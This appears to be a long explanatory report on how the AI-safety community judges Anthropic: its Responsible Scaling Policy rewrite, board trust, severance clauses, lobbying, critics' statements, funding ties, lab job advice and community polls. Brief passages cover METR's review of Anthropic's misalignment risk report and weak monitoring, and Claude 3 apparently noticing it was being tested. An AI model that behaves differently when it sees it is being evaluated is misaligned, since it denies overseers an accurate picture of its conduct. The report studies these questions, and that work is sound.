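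Anthropic admitted that it withdrew the promise before facing the choice it feared, between pausing and falling behind. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it said it had rejected this because it would defeat the purpose of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly is better than that, though it still leaves people without the protection they thought they had.

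The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy noted in a personal LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. One reader commented that employees had described the policy differently over the years, talking about revising it as they learned more but never about keeping it only if every competitor adopted one too.

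In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that hardly anyone thought Anthropic should go through with a senseless pause merely because it had promised to. But he argued that a company is still answerable for breaking a promise, and for making one it was always going to break, even when breaking it is the right decision. In his follow-up assessment of the new policy, he added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. For example, an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 because it would stop if necessary cannot take back two years of work on its models.

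Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay development. The promise applies to what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could make AI progress twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
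| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is the usual situation in a race and probably the one in which people most wanted reassurance in 2023. Its two promises to delay also apply only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and it conceded that it would often lack this information.

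Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with a commitment to disclose more. It would publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, have outside experts review some of these reports, and keep a public list of safety goals. It described the goals as targets on which it would grade itself, not as hard commitments. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, when it issued version 3.4.

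On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". METR's estimate from five days earlier was consistent with this, although it used a later, shorter comparison period than the policy does.

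Until February, a finding like this would have obliged Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place or stop. The February policy instead calls for ambitious security research, tests of Claude's behaviour, outside review of the risk report, and complete records of important AI development work, which other AI systems search for signs of trouble. Anthropic also lists what the whole industry should be able to show at that point. For example, a developer should be able to argue that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

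### The trust and the board

Anthropic appears to have kept its written promise to give an independent body power over its board. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors even now that the company is public.

Samin doubted that this power is significant. When he wrote, the company's agreement with its investors was secret, and he thought its terms might prevent the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive. Some people at Anthropic told him they didn't know how much real power or expertise the trust and the board had. He also found no sign that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust had put on the board, cared particularly about catastrophic risk from AI.

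Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the trust tried to overrule Amodei, so none of this shows that it has failed. The founders still hold a majority of shareholders' votes, so the trust can check them only if the directors it appoints are willing to oppose them. Even then, those directors might find, as OpenAI's did in 2023, that their formal authority is not enough.

Investors can also influence a company without holding seats on its board. Amodei acknowledged this in a message to staff about seeking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that the prospect of future investment gives investors "some soft power", and that Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for more. Samin argued that Anthropic doesn't hold firm, citing its opposition to a rule in a California bill that would have made computing providers check who their customers were. He said the rule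 hardly affected Anthropic but did affect Amazon, one of its largest investors.

### Severance agreements

In July 2024, two months after OpenAI's silence agreements became public, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong revealed that Anthropic had used similar agreements. Some departing employees had signed severance agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or to mention that restriction.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that this conflicted with the company's mission and that the company had recently begun removing the terms. He said former employees could raise safety concerns and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against them. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this. Habryka called that a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen clearly prohibited signers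 from saying so. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his had been explicit.

The critics have the stronger case, because Nanda was describing his own contract. Samin adds that at least one employee objected to the clause and that Anthropic refused to change it. But the terms came with severance agreements, so they probably affected fewer people than OpenAI's did. Anthropic has since stated in its 2026 policy that no such clause may stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

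### Lobbying

Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that the law should require companies to test and audit models regularly during training, and that models should have to meet certain standards before release. Samin argues that Anthropic then worked against such laws. His main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

As first written, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to focus instead on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It also opposed a new state agency that would set and enforce safety standards. It reasoned that nobody yet knew the best precautions, and that its own safety policy, then less than a year old, had proved full of ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product.

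Samin counts nine amendments that Anthropic requested. Legislators made five in full and three in part, but Anthropic did not formally endorse the bill. Its final letter was mildly favourable. Unlike its earlier letter, it did not state a position in the subject line, which the governor's staff use to sort letters. The governor vetoed the bill that September. Samin accepts that the other leading companies mostly behaved worse, and that the letter undercut opponents who predicted disaster for the industry. Some of his other charges, including that Anthropic privately opposed mandatory safety policies in Europe, rest on sources he does not name.

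In 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark objected that fines under New York's RAISE Act were "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so his claim was wrong or at best very misleading. In February 2026 Anthropic listed the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Europe's code of practice among the rules its own policy had helped to inspire, though critics say the company had tried to weaken two of the three.

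Anthropic has a better claim to credit for SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing the law when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that it had argued for a stronger version. In June 2026 he also called for giving the government the power to block the release of dangerous models.

Then, in October, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted reached the press. It would have overridden parts of state law, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company wanted federal law to override state law only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and would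 rewrite the section to make that clearer. Mowshowitz did not think the draft came close to such a standard. He was also troubled that Anthropic was still circulating it in September, the month Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

### Replies to Samin and Amodei's defence

Readers of Samin's essay disagreed about how much the community was at fault. One supporter replied that rationalists and effective altruists had trusted OpenAI and been "fooled once", had then trusted Anthropic and been "fooled twice", and were now hostile to Samin because they were embarrassed. The supporter also claimed that Anthropic had broken most of its safety commitments. This is an overstatement, because the company did set up the trust and applied its ASL-3 safeguards when its policy required them.

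In a thread on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, one participant demanded a quantitative model showing that supporting Anthropic was a bad bet. Another replied that some ethical considerations are hard to quantify, such as how people would react if they learned that a company was building minds that might well kill everyone. Samin's essay quotes three critics who instead asked Anthropic to estimate the risk it creates and compare it with the risk it removes. They knew of no such estimate.

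Amodei came closest to answering this in his October 2026 reply to Calvin, though he gave no numbers for risk. He argued that the things Anthropic had done for safety over the previous year, at real commercial cost, far outweighed the things Calvin had criticised. His examples included:

- biological filters so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones
- the delay to Mythos, which gave the company time to build safeguards against hacking
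- a ban on selling to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries
- the clash with the US government in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on how the military could use its models.

A company that cared only about growth would probably have avoided several of these actions. But most of them concern misuse or national security, while Samin mainly worries that Anthropic speeds up the race and would not stop if it found that nobody could control the next system. Amodei conceded that some of the incidents on Calvin's list were mistakes, including the handling of the draft bill and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". He defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

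Some employees have left with doubts. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned on February 9, 2026, two weeks before Anthropic replaced the RSP. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had often seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to let values govern actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular commitment, so his letter is better evidence of pressure inside the company than of broken promises. Jacob Coxon was more direct when he left that September. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first", Fortune reported.

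### The MisAnthropic statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the three-sentence *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

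The signatories have little else in common. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that open-source advocates and AI ethicists had signed alongside safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos, signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI, who campaign to stop frontier development. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger in a company that believes its own dominance is for the greater good.

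This broad coalition shows that many groups distrust Anthropic, but for incompatible reasons. Someone who thinks fear of AI is a pretext for regulation can sign the sentence about self-serving rules, and so can someone who thinks Anthropic opposed rules that were already too weak.

The evidence supports some of the charges better than others. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors each version of Claude helps build the next in a "virtuous cycle", so it presented as an advantage the process it warns about. "Quietly weakened" fairly describes the changes to the RSP in 2024, but not the much larger change of February 2026, which the company announced and explained at length. The claim about lobbying is partly right, but it leaves out SB 53 and Anthropic's support for chip export controls that its business partners disliked.

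In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but were "pedal to the metal" in private. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment.

Within the AI-safety community, support came mainly from people who want to stop or slow frontier development. The signatories included Nate Soares of MIRI, Samin, Connor Leahy and David Krueger, along with some academic safety researchers, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and the director of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. But the names published on the first day included nobody listed as working for METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Coefficient Giving or 80,000 Hours. Russell was not among them either, nor were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton,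 two of the best-known scientists to have warned about AI.

Their absence does not prove that they disagreed. Some may not have known about the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. But a critic of Anthropic had an obvious reason to hold back, because the statement does not compare Anthropic with other labs. Mowshowitz, who was not on the first list either, had written a few weeks earlier that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

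### The safety index and METR's review

A few months before Tegmark signed the statement, his own Future of Life Institute had ranked Anthropic first in its summer 2026 index, which grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic received a C+. This doesn't contradict the statement, because the index compares Anthropic with its competitors, while the statement is about whether anyone should call it safe. Even as the top grade, a C+ is poor for an industry whose own leaders say its products could kill everyone.

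METR's review of October 20, 2026 is more useful for judging the new RSP, because it examined one of the risk reports that Anthropic now offers in place of its promise to pause. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

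Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic see the evidence and publish an unflattering verdict, as it said in February it would. But limited capability is less reassuring with each new model, and three weeks later the company announced that it had reached its threshold for accelerated progress. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

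## Do funding and jobs weaken the community's criticism of the labs?

Funding and jobs probably soften some of the AI-safety community's criticism of the labs, especially of Anthropic, but other members still attack the labs in public. The ties are large and well documented, but an effect on anyone's judgement is much harder to show, because a person who thinks well of Anthropic for good reasons is also more likely to invest in it, work there and defend it.

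### Who has a stake

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, also invested early in Anthropic. According to KSL, their spokesperson told the New York Times that they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They did not name the non-profit. The transfer removes the personal gain but not every conflict. If the money eventually goes to causes they support, those causes will have more to spend when Anthropic does well.

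Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which OpenAI later asked to help analyse the Hugging Face break-in. So a group funded by early Anthropic investors was examining a failure at Anthropic's main rival. Nothing suggests that Redwood slanted its work, but readers of its analysis should know about the connection.

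Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less personally at stake in the rivalry between the two labs. One of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, had left for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

People have also moved from the funder to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, both formerly of Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's old name), joined Anthropic in 2025. Others have left labs for jobs that involve monitoring them. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

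Effective altruists were prominent among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In December 2023 TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* counted at least two with ties to the movement, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Christiano left in 2024, and several later appointees came from outside the movement, including Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Trustees are paid only for their time, according to Anthropic, so they have less financial reason to be lenient with the company than an employee with shares.

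### Tallinn invested and Dai declined

Jaan Tallinn has explained his choices more openly than most investors. In LessWrong comments in 2025, he described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons why any better policy would have to take his situation into account:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would not have stopped Anthropic.
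- He gives more when he is richer.
- The world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to be worth the most.

The third reason is a form of insurance that effective altruists call mission hedging. Someone who fears floods might buy shares in a company that profits from them, to have more money for relief when one comes.

A rough calculation shows why the policy appeals to him. Suppose, for illustration, that he put $60 million into Anthropic, that other investors would have supplied 90% of that money if he hadn't, and that his stake grew tenfold before he sold it. He would have added $6 million to Anthropic's funds and $540 million to what he could give away. The investment would be a mistake only if each dollar added to Anthropic did more than 90 times as much harm as each dollar of his grants did good. If nobody would have replaced his money,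 the threshold would be nine times.

The calculation leaves out Tallinn's endorsement, which other investors could not have replaced. He thought it plausible that having investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped Anthropic recruit at first, though he was unsure. He had hesitated because investing might signal approval, and he discussed that risk with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky around the time he invested. He still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

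The insurance may also pay out late. Tallinn confirmed that he had given less because he was short of assets he could easily sell, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. If AI advances as fast as he fears, money that arrives a few years late may do much less to improve safety.

People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He conceded that this is a fair criticism under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If every worried investor refused to invest, that might make a difference even if one investor's refusal would not. He cited Wei Dai's decision not to invest as an example of this reasoning.

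Dai replied that he had not reasoned that way. He was too confused about how to apply such theories to people, and he suspected that human decisions vary so much that hardly anyone's choice is linked to anyone else's in the way the theory requires. He relied on common-sense ethics instead. He wanted to avoid bias and any show of approval, and he did not want to take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe.

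Dai's choice protects his judgement better than Tallinn's does, but leaves him with less to give away. Tallinn's case is good if his money really was replaceable and he still listens to critics of Anthropic. His public doubts in 2023, and the C+ that the institute he co-founded gave the company, are some sign that he does.

### 80,000 Hours on working at a lab

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving, has sent many safety-minded people towards the labs. The verdict in its main advice on the subject, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), has always been "it's complicated", but the advice has become more cautious.

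In the first version, 80,000 Hours emphasised career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that make someone more useful later. It thought that work that broadly advanced AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many such jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It declined to say which of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic people should choose. One EA Forum reader pressed it to be more opinionated because the choice of lab seemed important. Another said that asking whether to work at a lab was becoming like asking whether to work at a leading oil company, "including in non-renewables roles". 80,000 Hours' representative replied that a careful AI project, unlike an oil company, might greatly reduce the risk of extinction.

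Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that the charity had begun revising the advice that May because the previous year's events had made it more concerned. The new version warned that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards dangerous systems. It advised readers to avoid sales, fundraising, operations and capability research unless they trusted the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. It still recommended many jobs in safety research, security and policy.

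80,000 Hours also rejected the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. It argued that a company that offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, you would probably do more harm. It told readers to be ready to quit and to keep friends outside the company, because high pay and colleagues' views can change people's minds without good arguments. It also warned that a former employee's shares might worry later employers who value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators.

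The charity also disclosed more about its own ties. In 2023 it noted beside a link to an article by Karnofsky that he had co-founded its largest funder. The later version adds that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. This is relevant to readers deciding whether to trust advice about jobs at Anthropic.

### The dispute over the job board

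In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who thought the charity was exposing its readers to harm, wrote privately to its staff about its job board. The board described its vacancies as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, but some had little to do with safety. OpenAI was hiring an IT support engineer, and Anthropic was hiring a product manager to prototype services for customers. Ellen argued that such listings helped the labs scale up, and that most readers would not know about OpenAI's record or the worries about Anthropic. Nine months later he published the letter, complaining that the charity had removed one job and changed little else.

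Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied in February 2024 that working in a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". Ellen also doubted the value of many safety jobs. He thought a safety researcher who could not keep up with the company's scaling had a nearly ceremonial role and helped the company look responsible. A commenter answered that even a powerless safety researcher can talk to capability researchers at lunch, learn what the lab is doing and blow the whistle if it behaves recklessly. Ellen replied by asking when they would do it, if not now.

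The criticism grew after the public learned of OpenAI's silence agreements. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) wrote that OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless that effective-altruist organisations should stop advertising its jobs. The post scored 266 points on the EA Forum. Raemon personally wanted Anthropic's jobs removed too, but thought the case was less clear.

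The head of the 80,000 Hours job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise safety. The board had already restricted its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. He said a listing was not an endorsement of the company. Critics replied that it looked like one, and a community organiser threatened to stop recommending 80,000 Hours unless it put warnings on the board. The board already linked its OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic listings to an 80,000 Hours article on the subject.

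Ellen complained again in 2025 that the charity was still recommending talented engineers to Anthropic. A reader checked and found that most of the recommended jobs were at least vaguely related to safety, but some seemed likely to help only by making Anthropic more powerful.

The charity restricted OpenAI's listings first, when its funder's closest personal ties were to Anthropic, which could suggest bias. But OpenAI had just lost the leaders of its main safety team and admitted to threatening people's equity, so an unbiased adviser might well have done the same. The funder had also once had strong ties to OpenAI, through its 2017 grant and board seat. The charity advises against most non-safety jobs at Anthropic too, which is hard to explain as a favour to the company.

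Other advisers are stricter. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an EA Forum post, says the answer to whether to work at a frontier lab is "always 'No'", arguing that no lab's safety work is on track to solve the hard problems. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also appealing to people already working at the labs. Its *What should you do next?* told them that they had rare influence that might soon disappear, and praised OpenAI staff who had publicly challenged the company's political activities.

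### Did funders discourage criticism?

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has made the most detailed accusation against Open Philanthropy. In a long comment in 2024, he wrote that it avoided grantees who might say controversial things, strain Moskovitz's relationships or annoy potential allies. He thought it would never state these conditions, and that people who did not pick up on them would get less money. He warned that he was speculating about hidden motives and was more likely than usual to be wrong.

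Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had once been very nervous about criticism of the labs but had since relaxed. In his view, it had no goodwill left at OpenAI to protect after the fight over Altman's dismissal. He thought criticising Anthropic was still "slightly risky", especially for someone who said the company was harmful or should stop, but mixing praise with criticism was fine. He considered other subjects, including work with the political right, a worse problem. Habryka had an interest in the matter, since he said his own organisation, Lightcone, could not get Open Philanthropy's money.

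A second critic, who worked on policy, said Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain several people who wanted to explain the danger of AGI plainly to politicians. The critic thought the funder had steered talent towards testing models and writing scaling policies because it trusted the labs too much. But the critic also said that these restraints had eased and that the funder had done a great deal to build the field. Neither critic named anyone who had lost a grant for criticising a lab.

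Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy and once sat on Anthropic's board, replied around the end of 2024. He wrote that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned someone down were wrong, and that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on major points. He thought that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks and that his grantees criticised them too rarely. He acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of the money, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy. Donors' preferences therefore do limit grants, though this limit has nothing to do with protecting labs.

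When readers doubted that grantees often criticised the companies, Muehlhauser posted about 30 links to examples, most of them on Twitter. Habryka pointed out that two came from Vox journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser conceded the mistake. A colleague had picked the examples by convenience. They show that a grantee could criticise a lab openly, but not how many others kept quiet.

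People have also criticised Open Philanthropy with little hesitation. *Criticism thread*, an EA Forum discussion, invited complaints about the funder, and one contributor pointed out that there was no public record of it making a grant to Anthropic. A podcast episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, gave Habryka's complaints a wider audience, and its hosts invited anyone who disagreed to come and argue. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2026 statement against Anthropic, had received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023.

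Social pressure also works in the other direction. The LessWrong post *Hot take* complained that the movement was too purist, and cited a suggestion to blacklist whoever had approved the OpenAI grant. It argued that safety-minded people lost influence by leaving OpenAI and that only the big labs had enough computing power to solve alignment. Readers objected, and a DeepMind employee said that METR, an outside group, had influenced their work. The post's prediction that Anthropic would lose relevance for lack of computing power turned out to be badly wrong.

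Some people may have softened their criticism of the labs to suit what they guessed Open Philanthropy would like, as employees and grantees do in most fields. This is more plausible than the claim that Open Philanthropy punished people for criticising labs, which the evidence does not support. Open Philanthropy supplied so much of the money that people could have lost a lot by guessing wrong.

### Anthropic's new philanthropists

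Anthropic's listing may soon create a larger conflict of interest than any of these. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL. Transformer valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when the company's valuation was $380 billion. Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund and matches the equity that employees donate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reported that about half of the staff take part and that roughly 20% of the shares in total should go to the public good.

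Little of this money has arrived. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders can revoke their pledges, as Dagens PS noted. Much of the money may go to other causes, such as malaria. But if 1% of the founders' pledges went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, more than five times what Transformer counted from Coefficient Giving since January 2024.

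Some of the recipients could be the groups that check Anthropic's work. The company's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer reported that Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, acknowledged that employees "could be a major source of donations" for such reviewers. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

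An EA Forum writer compared AI-safety non-profits funded with money from Anthropic shares to an institute funded by the drug company whose drugs it tests. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work. The writer predicted that money from Anthropic shares might exceed 40% of funding for AI-safety non-profits within five years, and expected donors to favour groups whose findings Anthropic could accept, without being asked. The writer acknowledged that thousands of employees may not think alike, and that governments and other foundations could dilute the employees' influence.

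Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, believes the bias already exists. According to Transformer, she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. That is hard to prove, since a funder might turn down a protest group for many reasons. Anthropic employees have given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who want to regulate AI, so their donations do not simply protect the industry. A better test will be whether any of them fund groups that want Anthropic itself to stop.

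### The harsher reception of Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI and announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Its stated aim was to automate all work. Epoch AI had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, and many people in the community had relied on its research.

The reaction to the launch was quick and mostly hostile. Habryka wrote on Twitter that the launch seemed to confirm that Epoch's research was feeding directly into frontier capability work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute praised the founders' earlier research but said he was sad to see them do this. The launch did have some support, as one early investor, Marcus Abramovitch, described himself as an effective altruist. Nobody polled the community, so the evidence of its reaction is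 mostly social media posts.

Anthropic was received much more warmly in 2021 than Mechanize was, although it has since done far more to advance AI than a small start-up could. Anyone who judges companies only by how much they speed up AI should have been harder on Anthropic. The difference makes more sense if people weigh a company's benefits against its harms. Anthropic promised safety research and published a lot of it, while Mechanize's founders promised wealth and abundance and argued that full automation was coming anyway. Someone who thinks Anthropic's research outweighs its contribution to the AI race can consistently welcome it and condemn Mechanize.

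Timing also explains some of the difference. By 2025 people had watched OpenAI abandon several of its promises, and they might have been colder to a new Anthropic too. Some critics also thought Mechanize's founders had used knowledge and a reputation that safety donors had paid for. But Anthropic's founders had drawn on the community's trust as well, and their safety motives won them years of goodwill before anyone could measure the results. People connected to the community therefore don't get its approval automatically, but a convincing account of why they are building AI helps a great deal.

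TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Mechanize was working with Anthropic on training environments. If so, a critic who condemns Mechanize for making the environments but excuses Anthropic for training its models on them needs a reason to treat the two companies differently.

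## What do surveys and polls show about the community's views?

Existing surveys and polls suggest that most of the AI-safety community wants AI development to slow down, that most also accept safety work inside the labs, and that people are divided over the labs themselves. These surveys and polls mostly cover related questions, such as whether to slow AI down or take a job at a lab. Nobody has published a survey of a representative sample of the community on whether OpenAI or Anthropic is good for the world.

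A representative survey would be hard to run because nobody has a list of members to sample from at random. Organisers have relied on forum posts, personal contacts and conference invitations, which reach some parts of the community much better than others.

### Direct questions about the labs

LessWrong users came closest to voting directly on Anthropic in March 2024, just after it released Claude 3. In *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, they could agree or disagree with nearly 30 statements and add their own. The statements included "I think Anthropic's counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation" and "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk". Another was that Anthropic had probably brought forward the date of superintelligent AGI.

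Participants commented on only one result, which was that many users rejected the statement about Claude 3. One participant, who had said most AI-safety people were confused about such releases, then wrote that maybe everyone thought this one was fine. This is weak evidence of views on Anthropic as a whole, since someone can object to the company's existence without thinking this release mattered much.

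The longest criticism in the discussion was of this kind. Its writer thought Anthropic's strategy would work only if safety research could roughly keep pace with capability. Otherwise the company would keep seeing behaviour that might be dangerous, such as Claude 3 apparently noticing that it was being tested. Stopping each time to investigate would hurt investors, and every false alarm would make the next stop harder to justify. As a test, the writer asked whether Anthropic should still scale up as fast if it were the only leading lab and nobody could catch up soon. The writer guessed that it should not, because researchers still had much to learn from existing models.

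The poll was meant to find topics for debate, and its votes are weak evidence of what the community believes. The people who vote are usually those who care most, and they may lean the same way. Suppose 1,000 people read a statement and exactly half agree with it. If 2% of those who agree vote, and 6% of those who disagree do, there will be 10 votes for and 30 against. The statement will seem to have 25% support when it has 50%.

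The votes were also public, so an Anthropic employee, or someone hoping to become one, might not want to vote against the company under a name that colleagues recognise. Voters could see how others had voted, too. A user of an earlier LessWrong poll asked the site to hide the totals until people had voted, and pointed out that statements posted early get more attention.

Small changes in wording also affected answers. One statement was about whether Anthropic's staff had told people privately that the company would not "meaningfully" advance the frontier with a product. Its author at first left out "meaningfully", then restored it after a participant complained. That participant switched from "no" to "yes", but anyone who had voted before the change had answered a different question. The poll also did not define "pausing development", so one participant explained what they would count as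 a pause.

A statement in a 2023 LessWrong poll was a better model for a survey question, though a silly one. Voters judged whether at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had been good for the world, compared with a scenario in which a time-travelling PauseAI activist had secretly paid its founders $10 billion each to stay out of the industry for 30 years. This gave voters a specific alternative to compare a lab with. But agreement would not show which lab a voter had in mind, and the voting had the same weaknesses as in the Anthropic poll.

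Interviews give a better idea of what experienced people think. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research group FAR AI, reports on interviews with 17 AI-safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked whether the community had made or was making any big mistakes, five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Three complained that the community was too cosy with these companies, partly because safety researchers there may want their own company to reach AGI first and cannot always speak freely.

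One of the interviewees, Daniel Filan, said that if worried environmentalists had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". But he was only partly convinced that the labs were contributing to a race, and he thought a movement needs people both working inside companies and pressing them from outside. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had given the public experience of AI and made policymakers pay attention.

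Five out of 17 is a minimum, because the interviewer did not ask everyone directly about the labs. The other 12 may have approved of the labs, disapproved without mentioning it, or thought other mistakes mattered more. The interviewer chose senior people with a variety of opinions, partly based on how easy they were to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, which probably made the group less hostile to the labs than the community's senior members as a whole.

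Other surveys about the labs don't cover whether the labs should exist. GovAI's *New Survey* asked 51 experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. It found broad agreement on many safety practices, but someone can agree that Anthropic should test its models and still wish nobody had founded it.

### Should people who fear AI take capability jobs?

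80,000 Hours put this question to the 22 people it thought best informed, including people it knew had a range of views. Eleven answered, anonymously. They wrote before the release of GPT-4, which one mentioned as upcoming.

Three were broadly against taking roles that advance AI capabilities, two were broadly in favour, and six said it depended:

| Advice | Experts | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
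| Broadly for | 8, 10 | One more employee speeds up AI very little, and can gain skills and influence that help safety |
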